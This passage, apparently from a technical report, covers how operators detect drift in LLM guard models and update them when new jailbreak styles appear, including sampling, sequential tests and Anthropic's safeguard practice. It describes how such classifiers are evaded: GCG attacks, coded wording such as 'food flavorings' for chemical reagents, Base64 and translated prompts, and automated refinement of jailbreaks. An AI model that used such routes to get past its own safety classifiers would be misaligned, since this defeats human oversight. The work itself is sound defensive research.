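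Most errors were outside the 400 apps that each method ranked as most uncertain. Those 400 contained at most 31% of a month's errors, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. With CADE's distance score, the most confident 1% of predictions were wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the typical error rate for all predictions. Some malware therefore looked more typical of harmless apps than many harmless apps did.

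Transcendent helped with some decisions but did not stop the decline. When Herzog and colleagues set aside the apps it flagged as unreliable, F1 on the remaining apps was 6 to 7 points higher. But without this step, F1 fell about as fast as it did for the underlying classifiers, and Transcendent's ability to identify errors declined faster than theirs. Updating the rejection threshold every month did not keep the workload steady. The target was to set aside about 12% of apps, but the average ranged from 9% to 24% across methods.

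These rates of decline are specific to one dataset, Hypercube. On three older datasets, performance declined mildly, stayed level or improved. Herzog and colleagues also studied changes that had accumulated in real apps and did not simulate an attacker who targets a particular classifier, so their results cannot show how quickly such an attacker would succeed.

The finding about confident errors is the most relevant to guard models, since Biswas found the same problem in prompt injection detectors. The monthly rates are less relevant because malware makes up about a tenth of Hypercube, far more than the share of harmful requests in the illustrative service, and because antivirus programs eventually label many apps, a source of labels that guard-model operators lack.

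Drift detection can still help decide when to update. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, group malware samples by similarity and treat changes in how clearly the groups separate as a sign of drift. Retraining when they detected drift generally gave accuracy within 1% of retraining on a fixed schedule, with much less computation. Detection needed no labels, but retraining did, so a guard-model operator would still have to find and label the new attacks.

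### Checks that do not depend on the guard model's score

The second model should be one that attackers have not optimised against. GCG needs its target's gradients, which outsiders can calculate only if they have the model's weights. When Leong tested an attacker that could only reword prompts and see DeBERTa's scores, one of 30 prompts got through. An operator who runs a publicly available guard model unchanged therefore makes GCG, the stronger attack, easier to carry out, and needs a private second model more.

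A general language model can serve as the second model at low cost. In Leong's tests, gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe after the attack, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. It cost about $0.017 per 1,000 queries, which would be $17 a day for the illustrative service if requests were of similar length. But it would wrongly flag about 7,000 requests a day. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of its disagreements with the guard model each day, they would find about two misses a day before the new jailbreak style appeared and seven after. This assumes that the model recognises the new style as well as it recognised Leong's attacks.

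The second model can also fail without anyone noticing. Reasoning models use part of their output limit on hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments), three of the models Leong tested returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, and the software replaced the empty replies with a default score. One of them, o3, needed about 46 tokens to return a valid score for half of the harmless prompts, but 117 for half of the attacks. A limit chosen on harmless traffic could therefore work in testing but fail mostly on attacks. Operators should record an empty reply as a failure rather than a safe verdict.

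Keeping a drift detector's thresholds secret makes it harder for attackers to study. Attackers can learn about the guard model's cut-off from refusals, but they learn nothing from a drift alarm that only staff receive. This advantage would disappear if the service changed automatically after each alarm, because attackers could observe the change. Operators can also use several window lengths and keep them private, so that one repeating pattern is less likely to escape every comparison. Secrecy makes evasion harder but does not guarantee that it will fail. Leong did not test whether periodically changing the second classifier would keep attackers from adapting to it.

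When reviewers draw requests at random from all the traffic, selection does not depend on any model's score, so attackers cannot reduce a request's chance of being selected by rewording it, slowing down or using more accounts. For labels collected after an alarm, Sethi and Kantardzic propose taking up to half from items on which two classifiers disagree and the rest from items on which they agree. Reviewers find more attacks per hour among the disagreements, but the remaining items can reveal attacks that fool both classifiers. Finding any attacks among those remaining items is slow when attacks are as rare as in the illustrative service.

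## Checking an alarm and updating the classifier

An alarm from a drift detector shows only that a monitored quantity has changed. The cause could be a broken log, a school holiday or a jailbreak style that the guard model misses. Retraining is the wrong response to most of these, so the operator should find the cause first.

### From alarm to decision

The checks that take minutes should come before those that take days:

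1. Rule out faults in the system. Compare the number of logged requests, the share of empty or default scores, and the software versions before and after the change. Then replay known attacks to check the guard model, its settings and any upstream model.
2. Find the requests that changed. Break the monitored number down by language, harm category, account and time of day. If no group stands out, cluster the embeddings of recent requests and look for clusters that have grown since the reference period.
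3. Label a sample from the groups that changed and from the rest of the unflagged traffic.
4. Estimate the miss rate, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.
5. Decide what to change, if anything.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Known attacks now score differently | Restore the earlier version or settings |
| New harmless subject, few false positives | Add reviewed examples to the reference data |
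| New harmless subject, many false positives | Add reviewed examples to the training data |
| More attacks of a familiar kind, same miss rate | Investigate the accounts; leave the guard model alone |
| New style that the guard model misses | Tighten the cut-off or add review for similar requests, then retrain |
| No cause found | Record a probable false alarm and keep the reference data as they are |

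A new style needs a more urgent response when attackers gain more from it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total sets a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. An operator could use a similar scale to decide which confirmed alarms justify an emergency update.

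### The cost of labels

In the illustrative service, reading random unflagged requests to find misses is too slow to be practical. Suppose a stronger model screens the unflagged requests and picks out the 5,000 most suspicious each day, which include 80% of the misses. This filter is less precise than the second classifier in the earlier example, but it makes the review feasible. The last column assumes that reviewing each request takes 30 seconds.

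| Requests after the change | Number per day | Misses | One miss in | Hours to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unflagged | 998,060 | 59 | 17,000 | 8,317 |
| Picked by the stronger model | 5,000 | 47 | 106 | 42 |
| All other unflagged | 993,060 | 12 | 84,000 | 8,276 |

Reading one day's 5,000 suspicious requests takes about 40 hours, which is the time set aside for an investigation. The review finds 47 misses, a clear increase from the 16 it would have found before the change. About 32 of the 47 use the new style, so reviewers will soon recognise the repeated odd framing as a template.

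Reviewers can also answer the question from a smaller sample. If they read a random 1,000 of the 5,000 and find nine misses, the best estimate for the whole group is 45. The 95% interval is about 21 to 85, all of it above the earlier level of 16. With the 941 harmful requests that the guard model flagged included in the total, the miss rate is 2.2% to 8.3%, compared with 1.6% before the change. Both rates exclude any misses that the stronger model did not pick.

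### Weighting the sample

To include those other misses, reviewers also need to read some of the remaining 993,060 requests. If they read 1,000 from each group, they would find about nine misses in 2,000 requests. Applying that rate to all unflagged traffic would give about 4,700 misses a day, 80 times the actual number, because suspicious requests make up a much larger share of the sample than of unflagged traffic.

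Weighting corrects this. If request *i* had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, each miss counts as 1/πᵢ misses:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the misses that reviewers found

A sampled miss counts as 5 if it came from the suspicious requests, which each had a one-in-five chance of selection, and as about 993 if it came from the others, which each had a chance of about one in 993. The estimate is unbiased because a miss with selection probability πᵢ contributes 1/πᵢ when selected and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly one. This holds even if the stronger model performs poorly, as long as every request has some chance of selection and the operator records that chance.

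The estimate is unbiased, averaging the correct 59 over many samples, but it is imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 109. In about 99% of samples, reviewers would find no miss among the other requests, and the estimate would be around 47. In the remaining 1%, a single miss would push it above 1,000. Moving most of the labels to the other requests would reduce the standard deviation only to about 87.

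It is therefore more useful to report the two groups separately. For the other requests, reviewers can calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. If they read *n* requests and find no miss, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 3/*n* the chance of finding none is *e*⁻³, or 5%. If they find no miss in 1,000 requests, the upper limit for this group is still about 3,000 misses a day. To lower it to 60 a day, they would have to read about 50,000 requests without finding a miss, which would take 50 days at 1,000 a day.

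### A random audit without alarms

A random audit of 1,000 of these other requests a day is worth keeping, even though it would find only one miss in 84 days on average, because it can detect a new style of attack that both the guard model and the stronger model miss. If 1,000 such attacks arrived every day, the flag count might not change and the suspicious requests would look normal. The audit would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one of these attacks on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

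The audit has to run before any alarm as well as after it, so that reviewers have an earlier miss rate to compare with the new one. The audit is also the only check in ordinary traffic on the assumption that the stronger model picks 80% of the misses. If the operator samples only suspicious requests, the others have no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

### Sequential tests of the miss rate

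A steady supply of labels makes it possible to test the error rate itself, so that harmless drift causes no alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, introduced a test that an operator can check after every new label:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a miss and 0 for a harmful request that the guard model catches. The average loss is the risk, in this case the miss rate.
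2. From labeled past data, calculate an upper confidence limit *U* on the normal risk.
3. After each new label, calculate a lower confidence limit *L* on the average risk since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm when *L* > *U* + ε, where ε is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate.

The lower limit must hold at all times simultaneously, so it is looser than an ordinary confidence limit, but it keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The data may keep drifting, and labels may arrive late or for only some of the requests.

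An average taken since the start of monitoring reacts more slowly to a change the longer monitoring has run. Suppose the illustrative service tolerates an increase of one percentage point and the miss rate rises from 2% to 5.9% after a year of monitoring. The average would take 126 days to pass 3%, even if the operator knew every label. If the rise came after only 30 days, the average would take about 10 days. To avoid this slowdown, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

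The larger obstacle is the number of labels required. Distinguishing a miss rate of 5.9% from a limit of 3% takes roughly 600 representative harmful requests, even for a single check at three standard errors. Reviewers would have to read about 600,000 random requests to find that many. A filtered sample requires less reading, but its weights allow a loss to reach 993 instead of 1, which makes the confidence limits much wider.

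Model-made labels can reduce the delay somewhat. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the same kind of alarm rule, with one human-labeled item and 15 items labeled by another model at each step. In a test on a question-answering language model, the true average error passed the allowed level at step 280. The method raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. In a test on images, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the added model labels and 800 with human labels alone. A method without human labels raised no alarm during the image test.

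The guarantee holds no matter how poor the model-made labels are, because the human labels correct their bias, but better labels make the alarm come sooner. In the question-answering test, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the smallest labeling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. These tests allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm, and errors were far more common in them than misses are in a guard model's traffic.

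*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a way to detect harmful shifts from the inputs alone. Such a test must rely on assumptions, since the same texts and scores can occur with different miss rates. The paper on prediction-powered monitoring argues that the method's false alarm guarantee depends on the deployed model's calibration, which is difficult to check.

### Retraining on the guard model's own labels

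Once reviewers have confirmed a new style, the guard model has to learn it. Self-training can do this without new human labels. Piet and colleagues tested it on their dated jailbreaks, starting with a detector trained on one month of human labels. Each week, the current detector labeled the new requests, and they retrained it on everything collected so far, treating its labels as correct. Over the whole period, this reduced misses from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same result as weekly retraining on true labels.

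Self-training did much worse when Piet and colleagues cut corners. The table gives miss rates.

| Setup | False positive rate | Never retrained | Own labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of starting labels, weekly retraining | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One week of starting labels, weekly retraining | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week of starting labels, monthly retraining | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
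| One month of starting labels, retraining weekly on only the most uncertain half | 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% | Not tested |

With only a week of starting labels, the detector made more labeling errors and then trained on them. Selecting the most uncertain requests left out the clear examples that would have kept it accurate. Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, so the small differences mean little. But the gap between 2.7% and 0.2% amounts to about 100 jailbreaks in a dataset of 3,900.

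Self-training would also be harder in the illustrative service because harmful requests are rare there. In the research data, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds about 20 harmless requests to some 3,900 jailbreaks. The illustrative guard model flags 999 harmless requests and 941 harmful ones a day, so more than half of its "harmful" labels would be wrong. It would also label 40 of the 50 new attacks as harmless and then be trained on those wrong labels. Self-training suits slow drift, where the guard model still catches most examples of each variation. An operator should have people check the flags before using them as labels.

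### Testing whether a prompt is a jailbreak

Piet and colleagues also developed a method for attacks that look nothing like the training data. Active monitoring tests what a prompt does:

1. Select requests that received a harmful reply, according to OpenAI's moderation classifier.
2. Have a language model separate the harmful question from the wording around it. GPT-4o-mini did this correctly 95% of the time.
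3. Put ten other harmful questions into the same wording, each about a different type of harm, and send the results to a small language model.
4. Count the types of harm in the replies. If there are at least five, classify the original prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm helps distinguish a general-purpose jailbreak, which gets harmful answers to many different questions, from a long prompt written for one purpose, which often gets the same answer whatever question the test inserts.

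At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had received a harmful reply. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks, including those that had not produced a reply the classifier recognised as harmful. On unfamiliar automated attacks, it caught 79% of successful GCG prompts and 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%.

A 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 requests a day in the example service, so the method works better as a follow-up to an alarm. If reviewers find 32 prompts with the same framing, they can test that framing once with ten questions. A positive result is strong evidence of a reusable jailbreak, but a negative result is weaker evidence against one, because the small model may refuse a prompt that works on the service's own model, and some attacks work for only one question.

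### Learning from a few examples

A guard model may need very few correct examples of a new style. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a small guard model, based on GPT-2, that measures how far a prompt lies from typical safe and unsafe prompts. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system updates the model on that prompt. The update uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

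The researchers tested ten attack methods and updated the model on one prompt at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although some attacks took up to 38. Prompts in Base64 or translated into Zulu were among the hardest. On older prompts, the updated model kept an F1 score of about 85%, compared with 80% when the researchers retrained all its parameters. The 32 examples from one day's review in the illustrative service might therefore be enough for a first update.

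The experiment doesn't test the main risk of automatic updates, which is that the guard model learns to block harmless requests because they are unfamiliar. The unfamiliar prompts used for updating were all harmful, so a model that learned to block anything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly on the new attacks. If a service opened in Indonesia, the same system could treat ordinary Indonesian requests as unfamiliar and learn to block them. Reviewers should therefore label the examples before the guard model learns from them.

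Xin and colleagues tested which examples to use when updating a classifier after an alarm. DriftGuard updates its toxicity classifier on 800 labeled comments. The planned mixture is 280 toxic comments with low scores, 200 comments that attack identity groups and that the classifier probably missed, 200 harmless comments with high scores, and 120 comments about which the classifier is uncertain. On DynaHate, this update raised recall (the share of toxic comments caught) from 0.711 to 0.852. Updating on 800 random comments instead, half of them toxic, raised it to 0.817.

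Much of this improvement may come from a lower cut-off. Xin and colleagues chose each classifier's cut-off to reach a recall of 0.85 where possible, but they used new data to set it only for the updated classifiers. The original classifier might also have reached 0.85 with a new cut-off. The published figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 63% to 71%, and macro F1, which weighs both classes equally, barely changed. A guard model with either rate would be unusable. The targeted examples beat the random ones by 3.5 points, which is better evidence that choosing likely errors helps, but selecting them requires true labels.

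### When automatic recalibration stops working

After an alarm, some systems recalibrate without new labels. Leong tested a method based on weighted conformal prediction, which returns every plausible label for a request and is designed to include the correct one 90% of the time. If both "harmful" and "harmless" are plausible, or neither is, the system abstains.

After an alarm, the method applies importance weighting to labeled past examples. It calculates the weights by training a simple classifier to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. Leong limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10 to prevent a few examples from dominating.

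For three of the four guard models, the classifier separated past examples from new traffic perfectly. Every past example therefore looked completely unlike the new traffic and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, so the method had stopped adapting, but it produced no error message. With Llama Guard on paraphrased attacks, the returned labels included the correct one only 17.5% of the time before reweighting and 19% after.

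The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, would have made this failure look like a success. It equals (Σ*w*ᵢ)²/Σ*w*ᵢ² and falls when a few examples carry most of the weight. Here all the weights were equal, so it was about 300 out of 300, the best possible value. The perfect separation probably arose partly because there were more dimensions than examples. When Leong split unchanged traffic at random for one guard model, the classifier reached 94% accuracy on its training examples but did little better than chance on new ones.

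Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions partly fixed the problem. On real jailbreaks, the system included the correct label for 88.5% of requests with Llama Guard, up from 55.5%, and 89.5% with ShieldGemma, up from 69.0%. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers. Leong did not measure how often the system included both labels, so some of the improvement may come from abstaining more often.

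The test was also unfair to the method because all the past examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, and reweighting harmless examples cannot show how the guard model scores harmful ones. But a real wave of jailbreaks may pose a similar problem. An operator who uses automatic recalibration should check how many weights are at their limits and fall back on human review if most of them are.

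### Testing and releasing an update

An update that catches the new style of attack can still make the guard model worse on other requests. Before release, the operator should compare the updated model with the current one on new-style attacks kept out of training, on older attacks, and on recent harmless traffic in each major language and subject.

Average scores can hide a regression. If both versions catch 98% of 1,000 older attacks, each misses 20, but the new version may miss 20 different ones, all in a style that the old version caught. The operator can find this by reading the attacks that only the new version misses. To check harmless traffic, the operator can run the new version in the background for a day. In the illustrative service, an increase in the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.15% would add about 500 flags, which is easy to see.

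The drift detector then needs new reference data, because the updated guard model gives different scores to the same texts. The operator can rescore stored requests with the new version, remove known attacks, and recalculate the normal level and alarm threshold. The operator can keep the existing embeddings if the embedding model is the same. Resetting the reference data before finding the cause of an alarm is dangerous, because it silences the alarm even if an attack caused the change.

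Frequent resets can also prevent detection. If the operator retrains weekly and sets CUSUM back to zero each time, the sum would reach only about 3.1 in a typical week after the illustrative change, below the threshold of 5. Running an old copy of the guard model in the background avoids this, because updates do not interrupt its series of flag counts.

Scheduled retraining suits slow changes in harmful requests, but a new style needs an earlier update. In the illustrative service, if reviewers find a new style and wait for the next weekly release, the average delay is three and a half days, or about 137 extra misses. An operator can keep the schedule for ordinary drift and release an extra update when a review confirms a serious new style. The alarm itself should trigger only the review, not the update.

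### Anthropic's published practice

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company planned to find and fix jailbreaks that help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Real-time classifiers block harmful requests and replies. Other classifiers look for jailbreaks afterward, and these can be more accurate because users do not have to wait for them. Anthropic expects this kind of misuse to require dozens of queries over weeks or months, so finding a jailbreak afterward can still help prevent it.

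Anthropic also looks for attacks outside its ordinary traffic. It offered $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across a whole field, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. It planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bug bounty systems too. Participants are trying to get past the safeguards, so their successful attacks show how often the classifiers detect a bypass. These attacks give an operator some of the labels that ordinary traffic lacks, although bounty hunters may use different styles from real attackers.

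Anthropic reported that it can often adjust a classifier within one to ten days, but that a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix. In the illustrative service, another 390 harmful requests would get through during a ten-day repair, almost as many as the 468 that get through before CUSUM raises its alarm. For Fable 5, Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin", which blocks some requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the harmful ones. An operator could widen such a margin during a repair to let fewer harmful requests through, accepting more false positives for a few days.

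In a policy clause archived in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), Anthropic commits to regularly updating its classifiers using data from offline monitoring, incident response and the bug bounty. Anthropic also reports that government testers in the United States and Britain built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and that it then used this work to improve its safeguards.

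*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, acknowledges that attackers typically develop new methods against defenses that used to work. Some exploit the system's design. Anthropic's earlier classifiers checked requests and replies separately, so an attacker could use "food flavorings" as a code for chemical reagents and receive a reply that looked harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads each reply together with the request. More training examples might not have fixed the old reply classifier, because it did not receive the request that explained the code.
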